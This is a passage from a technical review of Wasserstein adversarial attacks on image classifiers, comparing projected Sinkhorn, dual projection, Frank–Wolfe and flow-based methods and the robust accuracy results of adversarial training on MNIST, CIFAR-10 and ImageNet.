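In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) give the attacker a budget shared across images. They measure the distance between images with the ℓ∞ norm and set the radius to 8/255. With p = ∞, only the largest change counts, so this is the ordinary ℓ∞ threat model, in which no image may change by more than 8/255. With p = 2, the limit applies to the root mean square of the changes, so an attacker who leaves three-quarters of the images alone can change the rest by up to 16/255 each. Bai and colleagues gave five robust classifiers extra training against such attacks, which raised their accuracy at p = 2 by 1 to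 10 percentage points. For the three classifiers originally trained on additional data, accuracy at p = ∞ fell by 1 to 3 points.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, also let the attacker split an example, leaving part of its probability on the original image and moving the rest to an altered one. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.6% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 8/255, the lowest accuracy they found for it was 55.5% with p = ∞, 25.2% with p = 2 and 12.9% with p = 1.

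None of these figures can be compared with accuracy under a budget of 0.005 in a ball around an image, because the radius of 8/255 measures changes in pixel intensity rather than distance travelled. Shifting a black-and-white picture by one pixel produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times that radius. With p = 1, an attacker could therefore shift about one such picture in 32 and would have to leave the others unchanged.

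## Algorithms that search the ball for adversarial images

When the earth mover's distance limits the perturbation, projected gradient descent computes the gradient as before but must project onto the Wasserstein ball after every step.

### Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball

An ℓ∞ projection can treat each pixel separately, but in a Wasserstein ball, the values a pixel can take depend on the values of the others. Suppose four pixels in a row hold 0.25 of the mass each and the budget is 0.15. A gradient step lowers pixel 1 by 0.1 and raises pixel 4 by 0.1. This moves 0.1 of the mass three pixels, which gives a distance of 0.3, twice the budget.

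| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Earth mover's distance from the original | ℓ2 distance from the stepped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the step | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half the step | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.071 |
| Projection | 0.195 | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.305 | 0.15 | 0.067 |

Halving the step gives an image in the ball, but not the nearest one. The projection also changes pixels 2 and 3, which the gradient step did not change. Some of the mass from pixel 1 stops at pixel 2, and some of the mass that reaches pixel 4 comes from pixel 3, so the mass travels a shorter distance.

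In general, if w is the image after the gradient step and x is the original, the projection solves

min over z and Π ≥ 0 of ½‖w − z‖₂²,

subject to row sums of x, column sums of z, and Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

For a 224×224 colour image, the transport plan alone takes about 28 GB in single precision, according to Wu's master's thesis, *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2020). A general-purpose solver would be far too slow, because an attack may need hundreds of projections for each image. The difficulty also arises with time series, and the attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) must replace the usual clipping with a Wasserstein projection.

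### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues make the projection faster by adding an entropy term, as Cuturi had done for the distance itself:

min over z and Π of ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

with the same constraints. They set γ to 1/1,000 on MNIST and 1/3,000 on CIFAR-10.

The method, projected Sinkhorn, has three kinds of dual variable: αᵢ for each row, βⱼ for each column, and a single ψ ≥ 0 for the budget. Dividing the objective by γ and setting its derivatives to zero gives

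Πᵢⱼ = e^(αᵢ + βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1) and zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

Here ψ acts as a price on transport. When it is high, entries for long moves shrink and most of the mass stays where it is. Each round updates the three in turn:

1. **Rows.** Set αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ e^(βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1), which makes row i add up to xᵢ. This is the same as in the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm.
2. **Columns.** Choose βⱼ so that column j adds up to zⱼ. This is harder than in the ordinary algorithm, because zⱼ itself depends on βⱼ.
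3. **Budget.** Compare the plan's cost with ε and change ψ by (cost − ε) / Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ². If the plan is too expensive, the price rises. If the change would make ψ negative, halve it until it does not.

To see what the column update involves, let sⱼ = Σᵢ e^(αᵢ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1). The column sum is then sⱼe^(βⱼ), so βⱼ has to satisfy

sⱼ e^(βⱼ) = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

The unknown appears both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. The Lambert function solves equations of this kind. Lambert(y) is the number t for which t·eᵗ = y; for example, Lambert(1) ≈ 0.567. Substituting t = zⱼ/γ gives t·eᵗ = (sⱼ/γ)e^(wⱼ/γ), and therefore

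zⱼ = γ · Lambert((sⱼ/γ) e^(wⱼ/γ)).

The program then calculates βⱼ = (wⱼ − zⱼ)/γ from zⱼ. It must approximate each value of the Lambert function iteratively, which Wu and colleagues found took 26% to 32% of the running time. Each round also needs eight operations on n×n tables, compared with two in Sinkhorn's algorithm.

### Why the result falls short of the budget

Once the algorithm has converged, its image is always in the ball, because the transport plan's cost is within the budget and the true distance cannot exceed that cost. But the image may be far from the edge of the ball, because the entropy term favors plans that move mass in both directions between pixels.

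For example, let x = (0.7, 0.3), w = (0.45, 0.55) and ε = 0.1, with the two pixels one unit apart. The exact projection moves 0.1 to the right and gives (0.6, 0.4). With γ = 1, the regularised plan moves 0.082 to the right and 0.018 to the left. This uses the whole budget, but the resulting image, (0.636, 0.364), is only 0.064 from the original. If w is the original image, the exact projection leaves it unchanged, but the regularised projection returns (0.665, 0.335).

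Real images require a much smaller γ. Wu and colleagues explain that the squared difference is close to zero when w is close to x, but the entropy term does not shrink with it and is larger for images with more pixels. In tests by Wong and colleagues, a γ of 0.1 or more blurred the images so much that the attack found no adversarial examples.

However, γ can be too small. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical failures when γ was 1/2,000 on MNIST and 1/20,000 on CIFAR-10. A likely cause is the factor e^(wⱼ/γ), which overflows double-precision arithmetic once wⱼ/γ exceeds about 709. That would also explain why large gradient steps, which can make wⱼ large, cause similar failures.

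### Local transport

Wong and colleagues limit moves to a 5×5 neighbourhood, which makes the problem much smaller. With a k×k neighbourhood, each row of the plan has at most k² entries instead of n, so the work per round falls from O(n²) to O(nk²).

| Image or colour channel | Entries in the full plan | Entries with 5×5 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 614,656 | 19,600 |
| 32×32 | 1,048,576 | 25,600 |
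| 224×224 | 2.5 billion | 1.25 million |

With 5×5 moves, projecting 100 CIFAR-10 images typically took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each on a Titan X graphics processor. At that speed, the projections for 50 attack steps on all 10,000 test images would take about an hour.

The restriction rules out shifting a whole image by more than two pixels, but mass in a grey area can still in effect travel farther. It can move ten pixels, for example, if each pixel along the way passes the same amount to a pixel two places further on. The final image and the total work are the same as for a direct move. This requires mass at each pixel that passes it on, so it cannot move mass across the black background of an MNIST digit.

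Wong and colleagues found that limiting moves to a 3×3 neighbourhood weakened the attack on one robust MNIST classifier, while the larger neighbourhoods they tried performed about the same as 5×5. The test used projected Sinkhorn, so it is weak evidence about more accurate attacks. Still, long moves rarely give the most gain per unit of work if the gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

### Clipping and the pixel range

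Projected Sinkhorn limits how far mass travels but not how much can pile up on one pixel, so Wong and colleagues clip the excess. Clipping removes mass, which changes every other pixel's share of the total and can put the image well outside the ball.

Consider a row of nine pixels, black except for the first, second and last:

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixels 3–8 | Pixel 9 | Distance from the original, after scaling |
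|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After moving mass | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| After clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The move itself has a distance of 0.2. Clipping then raises pixel 9's share of the mass from 40% to 50%, as if a tenth of the mass had moved across the row. Rescaling to the original total doesn't help, because it would raise pixels 1 and 9 to 1.25.

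To prevent such overshoots, *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* builds the pixel limit into the projection itself:

zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel j, where r = 1/(total pixel value of the original).

If the values in an MNIST image add up to 100, for example, no pixel may hold more than 1% of the mass.

The new limit adds a fourth kind of dual variable, φⱼ ≥ 0, and the projected pixel becomes zⱼ = wⱼ − γ(βⱼ + φⱼ). If a pixel stays below the limit, φⱼ is zero and the Lambert formula still applies. If it would exceed the limit, the algorithm sets the column sum to r, which only requires setting βⱼ = log r − log sⱼ.

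The paper also tightens the stopping rule, accepting a projection only when its plan exceeds the budget by no more than about 1% and its total mass is within 0.01 of 1. Wong and colleagues stop when the dual objective barely changes between rounds, which does not directly check either condition.

With the extra constraint, attacking the MNIST test set took 78 minutes instead of 34 on a P100 graphics processor. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous attack step cut the 78 minutes to 38.

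### Optimising the transport plan directly

Projected Sinkhorn looks for a new image and a plan that leads to it. Wu and colleagues search over plans alone. Any plan whose rows add up to x defines an image through its column sums, so the attacker's problem becomes

max over Π ≥ 0 of L(column sums of Π), subject to row sums of x and Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

This removes the constraint on the columns. The gradient is also easy to compute. Sending more mass to pixel j has the same effect on the loss wherever the mass comes from, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to every entry in column j as it does with respect to pixel j.

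The first method is still projected gradient descent, but each step updates the transport plan. The step produces a table G that usually breaks the constraints, and the projection finds the nearest valid plan Π by minimising ½ Σ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)². Without the budget, each row could be projected separately by subtracting the same number from all its entries and replacing negative results with zero. This number must make the row add up to xᵢ, and sorting the entries makes it quick to find.

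The budget links the rows, but a single price λ on transport is enough to account for it. For any given λ, the algorithm projects each row of G − λC and adds up the plan's cost. A higher λ never makes the plan more expensive, so bisection can find the right value:

1. Start with an interval that must contain the best λ. Its lower end is 0, and its upper end is (2 max |Gᵢⱼ| + max xᵢ) divided by the smallest distance between two pixels.
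2. Try the midpoint.
3. If the plan is over budget, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the interval is small enough.

Take two pixels one unit apart, with x = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, and suppose a gradient step turns the first row of the plan into (0.2, 0.8). This plan moves 0.8 of the mass, which is too much. For a price λ of up to 1.6, the projected row is (0.2 + λ/2, 0.8 − λ/2), so the exact answer is λ = 0.6. The interval starts at 0 to 2.6:

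| λ tried | Mass moved | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | 0.150 | Lower λ |
| 0.650 | 0.475 | Lower λ |
| 0.325 | 0.638 | Raise λ |
| 0.488 | 0.556 | Raise λ |
| 0.569 | 0.516 | Raise λ |
| 0.609 | 0.495 | Lower λ |

In the experiments, 15 halvings were usually enough to determine λ to within about 0.0001. Wu and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the final interval so that the result stays within the budget. They first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between projecting onto the row constraints and onto the budget, but it converged slowly.

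This dual projection is exact up to the tolerance of the bisection. It finds the nearest plan, but the resulting image may not be the one in the ball nearest to the stepped image. The attack is still valid, because searching over plans can reach the same images as searching over images directly.

### Frank–Wolfe and the two-pixel failure

The second method, an algorithm published by Frank and Wolfe in 1956, avoids projection altogether. At each step it replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation, finds the valid plan Π̂ that is best for this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it:

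Π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − ηₜ)Π⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηₜΠ̂, with ηₜ = 2/(t + 1).

A blend of two valid plans is always valid. The steps shrink on a fixed schedule, so there is no step size to tune.

Finding Π̂ means minimising Σ Πᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ over the valid plans, where H is minus the gradient. One could again put a multiplier λ on the transport cost, and each pixel would then send all its mass to the destination with the lowest Hᵢⱼ + λCᵢⱼ.

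Wu and colleagues show why this fails, again with x = (1, 0), ε = 0.5 and pixels one unit apart. Let H be 1 for mass that stays on the first pixel and −1 for mass that moves to the second. Moving mass is better for the attacker, so the best valid plan moves 0.5, as much as the budget allows. The correct multiplier is λ = 2, at which moving has a score of −1 + 2 = 1, the same as staying. Every split of the mass is then equally good, including moving nothing, which leaves the budget unused, and moving everything, which takes twice the allowed work. Rounding errors make this worse, since all the mass moves at λ = 1.999 and none moves at λ = 2.001.

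Adding an entropy term γ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ removes the tie. For each λ there is then exactly one best plan,

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ e^(−(Hᵢⱼ + λCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ e^(−(Hᵢₖ + λCᵢₖ)/γ),

which divides each pixel's mass among the destinations according to their scores. In the example, the amount moved is 1/(1 + e^((λ − 2)/γ)). With γ = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, this gives:

| λ | Moved without entropy | Moved with entropy |
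|---|---|---|
| 1.999 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2.000 | Any amount from 0 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 2.001 | 0 | 0.269 |

The amount moved now changes continuously, so bisection can find the λ that uses exactly the budget. Newton's method would normally be faster, but it sometimes failed to converge, perhaps because the change is still abrupt.

A smaller γ usually means more rounds in projected Sinkhorn, but it does not slow the bisection. On a P100, a round of dual projection was also five to seven times as fast as a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. A round of the regularised linear step was two to three times faster still. On an RTX 2080 Ti, however, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than dual projection on ImageNet.

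### Correcting bright pixels at the end

Neither method limits pixel brightness during the search. Wu and colleagues impose the limit afterwards by projecting the final plan onto the set of plans that also keep every column sum at or below the maximum pixel value. Their algorithm alternates between bisection on λ and gradient steps on a separate Lagrange multiplier for each pixel. It takes a few hundred alternations to reach reasonable precision, so they recommend running it only once, at the end of an attack.

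They tested the methods on 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5. The table gives the average distance from the original, together with the worst pixel value and the worst share of excess mass in the batch:

| Method | Average distance | Brightest pixel | Mass above the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Dual projection, before correction | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
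| Dual projection, after correction | 0.445 | 1.00 | Under 0.0001% |
| Frank–Wolfe, before correction | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank–Wolfe, after correction | 0.399 | 1.00 | Under 0.0001% |

Projected Sinkhorn used only 22% of its budget on average, which helps explain why clipping rarely pushed its images out of the ball. Without the correction, the more accurate methods produced pixels about four times as bright as the maximum. The correction fixes this, but an attack that optimises first and corrects later may miss better images that never exceed the limit.

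### Testing the accuracy of the projections

Wu and colleagues also tested accuracy on a problem with a known answer. They generated two random 20×20 images, each with a total mass of 1, that were 0.797 apart, and projected one onto balls around the other. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie on the edge of the ball, at a distance of 0.5. With a radius of 1, the image is already inside the ball, so it should stay at 0.797.

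| Method | Distance for radius 0.5 | Rounds | Distance for radius 1 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.001 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.0002 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.0001 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ = 0.00005 | Numerical failure | – | Numerical failure | – |
| Gradient descent with dual projection | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |
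| Frank–Wolfe | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

Even at the smallest γ that worked, projected Sinkhorn moved an image already inside the ball about 30% closer to the centre. In an attack, this happens at every step. If the gradient steps are small, the projection undoes most of their effect, so the image stays near the original and the classifier's accuracy barely falls. Projected Sinkhorn therefore needs large steps, which are less stable.

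The comparison is somewhat uneven because projected Sinkhorn computed each projection in a single run, while the other two methods took many steps to minimise the distance to the target image. Wu and colleagues do not report the number of steps. The test covers only one pair of random images, and a point at the correct distance from the centre is not necessarily the nearest one to the target. The test is still good evidence that projected Sinkhorn misses much of the ball, especially since its MNIST attack left most of the budget unused.

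### Searching over flows between neighbours

With the city-block distance, flows between neighbouring pixels can replace the transport plan, as in the exact algorithms of Ling and Okada. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) attack MNIST images by taking gradient steps on the 1,512 flows of an image, then projecting onto the set of flows whose absolute values sum to at most ε and that leave no pixel negative. Mass can pass through any number of pixels, so the attack does not need to restrict transport to a 5×5 window.

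With both attacks limited to 30 steps, the attack of Wegel and colleagues was about 160 times as fast as that of Wong and colleagues, but its adversarial images were about 1.2 times as far from the originals. Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments and say they have not evaluated the attack thoroughly. Their constraints set no upper limit on pixel values, so bright pixels would need separate treatment.

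The methods differ in what they search and in which constraints they respect:

| Method | Searches over | Work per round, full plan | Work per round, k×k moves | Exact projection | Stays within the budget | Respects the pixel maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | Images | O(n²) | O(nk²) | No | Yes, but clipping can break it | Only by clipping |
| Projected Sinkhorn with a pixel limit | Images | O(n²) | O(nk²) | No | To within about 1% | Yes |
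| Dual projection | Plans | O(n² log n) | O(nk² log k) | Yes, to the nearest plan | Yes | Only after correction |
| Frank–Wolfe | Plans | O(n²) | O(nk²) | None needed, but the linear step is approximate | Yes | Only after correction |
| Flow search | Flows between neighbours | No plan; a general convex solver | Not needed | Yes, to the nearest flow | Yes | No |

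## Experiments on attacks and adversarial training

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. An adversarial image within the budget proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when an attack finds none, a stronger attack still might. Early results for Wasserstein attacks made classifiers look much more robust than they do now, because the first attack searched only a small part of the Wasserstein ball.

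### The first results

Wong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.7% accurate on unaltered images. The attack reduced its accuracy to 3% at ε = 0.1, and adversarial training with the same attack raised this to 76%. A classifier trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes was 61% accurate under the attack, which suggested that robustness could transfer from one threat model to another.

Better attacks can only strengthen the first result, since 3% is an upper limit. The 76% and 61% figures are less certain, because projected Sinkhorn may have missed some adversarial images.

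### Undefended classifiers fail at much smaller budgets

Wu and colleagues attacked the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2019 work and a 50-layer ImageNet network. The table gives accuracy under attack, using the projected Sinkhorn setting that worked best at each budget.

| Dataset and accuracy without attack | ε | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe | Dual projection before pixel correction |
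|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 98.9% | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| | 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 94.8% | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% | 25.9% |
| | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, 72.0% | 0.001 | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection reduced accuracy to about 3% with only a twentieth of the 2019 budget. Even ε = 0.001, roughly equivalent to moving the mass of one average pixel to a neighbouring pixel, reduced accuracy to 30.3%.

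If anything, the comparison favours projected Sinkhorn. With the regularisation Wong and colleagues had used, the attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 85.7% for ε = 0.005, and the 65.6% in the table comes from weaker regularisation. Wu and colleagues also let the attack's images exceed the maximum pixel value, because they had no efficient way to correct them.

The last column shows how much the correction for overly bright pixels weakens an attack. On ImageNet, dual projection fooled the classifier on every image before the correction, so the classifier gets 7% to 9% of the images right only because of the correction. An attack that respected the pixel limit throughout might fool the classifier more often.

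The ImageNet test used 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point. Some of the projected Sinkhorn figures, such as 38.1%, therefore cannot be simple counts out of 100. The paper does not explain them, but the gap between the methods is far too large for this to matter.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* measures attack strength differently, by the average ε needed to fool a standard MNIST classifier. The average was 0.443 for the 2019 attack and 0.135 for the paper's own attack.

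### The 2019 defences under stronger attacks

The same paper reports attacks on the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. Dividing the paper's listed budgets by the number of pixels (784 for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10) gives the ε values in the table.

| Listed budget | MNIST ε | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | CIFAR-10 ε | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
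| 5 | 0.006 | 100% | 100% | 0.005 | 82% | 76% |
| 20 | 0.026 | 100% | 85% | 0.020 | 82% | 58% |
| 50 | 0.064 | 100% | 68% | 0.049 | 82% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 94% | 39% | 0.098 | 82% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.26 | 91% | 8% | 0.20 | 81% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 71% | 1% | 0.98 | 77% | 0% |

The defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept 20% accuracy at a listed budget of 100, which is an ε of about 0.1. Wong and colleagues had reported 76% accuracy at ε = 0.1.

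The conversion for CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the paper's formula scales each of the three channels separately and adds up their distances, whereas Wu and colleagues scale the whole image at once. If the experiments followed the formula, an ε of 0.098 would be about 0.033 on Wu and colleagues' scale, and the new attack would be even more effective than the table suggests.

Two other figures seem inconsistent. The rerun of the 2019 attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82% near ε = 0.1, higher than the original 76%, so the two runs must have differed. The 100% for MNIST exceeds the classifier's 97.3% accuracy on unaltered digits, perhaps because the test left out digits that the classifier already misclassified.

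The improvement came from two changes to the gradient step. The 2019 attack used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changed by the same amount, however little it affected the loss. The 2020 attack changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which put more of the change where it raised the loss most. It also took larger steps. At a listed budget of 100, larger steps alone lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82% to 55%, and the new direction lowered it to 20%. On MNIST the figures were 94%, 88% and 39%. At larger budgets, the step size accounted for more of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at a listed budget of 200, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 81% to 23%, and the new direction lowered it to 9%.

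Wu and colleagues attacked the same defended classifiers and reduced their accuracy further. At ε = 0.005, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 41.2%, against 76% in the table above. The difference in channel scaling could explain part of that gap, but it cannot explain the gap on MNIST, which has only one channel. At ε = 0.1, Wu and colleagues reduced accuracy on MNIST to 1.1%, while the other attack left it somewhere between 39% and 68%.

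The MNIST defence had made the classifier more fragile. At ε = 0.1, the standard classifier kept 63.4% accuracy under dual projection, and the defended one kept 1.1%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the defended classifier had overfitted to the attack used in training. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* suggests the same explanation and compares it to "catastrophic overfitting", in which classifiers trained on one-step ℓ∞ attacks learn to resist those attacks but not stronger ones. The CIFAR-10 defence did protect the classifier, since a standard one kept only 3.4% accuracy at ε = 0.005.

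### Retraining with stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues then trained new classifiers against Frank–Wolfe attacks, which were fast enough to run during training. They used 40 attack steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and up to 30 steps at ε = 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their three attacks, after pixel correction where they applied it.

| Test | Standard training | 2019 defence | Frank–Wolfe training |
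|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 98.9% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 63.4% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 94.8% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | 30.3% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | 3.4% | 41.2% | 56.8% |

On MNIST, the gain extends to attacks larger than 0.3, the maximum used in training. Training directly at 0.4 or 0.5 collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was more accurate than the 2019 defence both with and without an attack, but its accuracy without an attack was still 12 points lower than with standard training.

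These classifiers may also have adapted somewhat to their training attack. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, Frank–Wolfe and dual projection reduced accuracy to similar levels at ε = 0.005, 3.7% and 3.4%. On the classifier trained against Frank–Wolfe, they reduced it to 62.6% and 56.8%. A third attack that works on a different principle might lower the accuracy further.

The training runs in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* used a budget that grew from 0.1 to 10. The resulting classifiers were 92.8% accurate on unaltered MNIST images and 84.4% on CIFAR-10. Under the paper's own attack, they performed as follows:

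| Listed budget | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 67% | 41% | 14% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

The CIFAR-10 row is suspicious. An attacker with a listed budget of 1,600 (an ε of about 1.6) can make every change available at 200 and many more drastic ones, yet the share of images that fail rises by less than one percentage point. Larger attack steps did not help either.

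### When a failed attack is evidence

A larger ball contains every image in a smaller one, so the true worst-case accuracy can never rise with the budget. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack has missed adversarial images. This happened when Wu and colleagues ran Frank–Wolfe on the 2019 MNIST defence:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pixel correction | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
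| After pixel correction | 4.8% | 21.6% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

With a larger budget, the attack probably moved more mass onto pixels that were already bright, and the correction then undid more of its changes. Someone who ran only this attack at ε = 0.5 would have measured the defence's accuracy as 39.6%, but dual projection showed that it was at most 0.6%. Projected Sinkhorn had a similar problem on this classifier, with accuracy rising from 82.7% at ε = 0.3 to 90.5% at ε = 0.5 under weaker regularisation.

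Some ways of running the test hide this warning sign. The code for *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* raises the radius in small steps and records the first radius at which each image fools the classifier. It then counts that image as misclassified at every larger radius, so the measured accuracy can level off but never rise as the radius grows.

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the same attack succeeds on similar classifiers and other attacks also fail. Wu and colleagues' retrained classifiers partly meet this standard because three attacks failed on most images, at budgets where two of the three had almost completely defeated classifiers with standard training. But all three attacks rely on gradients, and their failure on an image doesn't prove that the image is safe.

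### Transfer from pixelwise robustness

The 61% that Wong and colleagues reported for an ℓ∞-robust classifier has the same weakness as their other defence results, and so does a result in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020). Jin and Rinard trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial examples, by penalising differences in its responses to random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Its accuracy was 69.95% on unaltered images and 66.02% under the 2019 Wasserstein attack. The small drop may reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the classifier, whose accuracy was only 40% under an ℓ∞ attack.

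*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) reports a harder test, which uses dual projection to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on pixelwise attacks. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both the Wasserstein attack and the attack it was trained on.

| Training | No attack | Training attack | Also Wasserstein, ε = 0.007 | Also Wasserstein, ε = 0.01 |
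|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| ℓ∞ with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 29.5% | 20.9% |
| ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 45.8% | 31.8% |
| ℓ2 with variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 48.3% | 47.6% |

Robustness therefore does transfer, but much less than it seemed to in 2019. The ℓ∞-trained classifier kept at least 26.0% accuracy at ε = 0.007, while the standard classifier of Wu and colleagues kept only 3.4% at the smaller budget of 0.005. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. At ε = 0.01, a tenth of the budget in the 2019 test, the ℓ∞-trained classifier's accuracy was down to 16.6%.

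Part of the reason may be how the attacks distribute their changes. Suppose a uniform grey colour channel has a value of 0.5 at every pixel and the budget is 0.01. If the attacker spreads the movement evenly, so that every second pixel gives 2% of its mass to a neighbour, each value changes by 0.01, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) used to train the classifier. If the attacker instead empties 1% of the pixels into their neighbours, the affected values change by 0.5. The 2019 attack tends to spread its changes and the later ones tend to concentrate them, so an ℓ∞-robust classifier should look better against the 2019 attack.

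The ℓ2-trained classifier did better than the ℓ∞-trained one, partly because more images survived the attack used in its training. Even among the images that survived each classifier's training attack, more also survived the Wasserstein attack at ε = 0.01 with ℓ2 training (48%) than with ℓ∞ training (35%).

The variation penalty discourages a classifier from giving very different outputs for any two images within the training ball. It raised accuracy in all four Wasserstein tests, with the largest gain, 16 points, for ℓ2 training at ε = 0.01. That result needs checking with another attack, because accuracy barely fell between the two budgets, whereas it fell by 14 points without the penalty.

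### Why perturbations followed the shapes in an image

Concentration also lies behind the disagreement over whether Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes in an image, as Wong and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by strong entropic regularisation, which makes each pixel share its mass with its neighbours. Suppose every pixel in a row gives 10% of its mass to each neighbour:

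| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Within the bright and dark areas, as much mass flows into each pixel as out of it, so nothing changes. At the edge between them, more mass flows out of the bright side than comes back. The perturbation therefore follows the edge, even though it doesn't depend on the classifier. The plan does 0.60 units of work to produce a change that needs only 0.08.

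Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the entropic regularisation, γ, in their Frank–Wolfe attack. The perturbations were sparse at γ = 0.001 and followed shapes in the image at γ = 10. Dual projection, which uses no entropy term, also produced sparse perturbations.

This is good evidence about the cause because the pattern appeared when they changed one setting of one attack. However, they judged the pattern by eye from a selection of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and did not measure how closely perturbations follow edges. Projected Sinkhorn also doesn't always produce clear shapes. Wu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 small steps to make their MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, and they note that larger steps often gave blurry perturbations that did not clearly reflect the image.

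Sparse perturbations can still depend on what an image contains, because the classifier's gradient depends on it. But the perturbations in adversarial images from the Wasserstein ball do not always trace outlines.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

The full results from *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* show where training against Wasserstein attacks helps with natural changes to images. The distortions were the same for every classifier. Each cell gives the accuracy of a standard classifier, then that of the paper's own defended classifier.

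| Distortion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% → 92.8% | 94.8% → 84.4% |
| Translation by 5% of the width | 97.8% → 91.2% | 94.5% → 84.0% |
| Translation by 10% | 85.8% → 82.3% | 94.5% → 84.0% |
| Translation by 20% | 48.3% → 49.3% | 93.6% → 81.7% |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5% → 91.0% | 91.6% → 82.8% |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7% → 88.7% | 86.6% → 81.3% |
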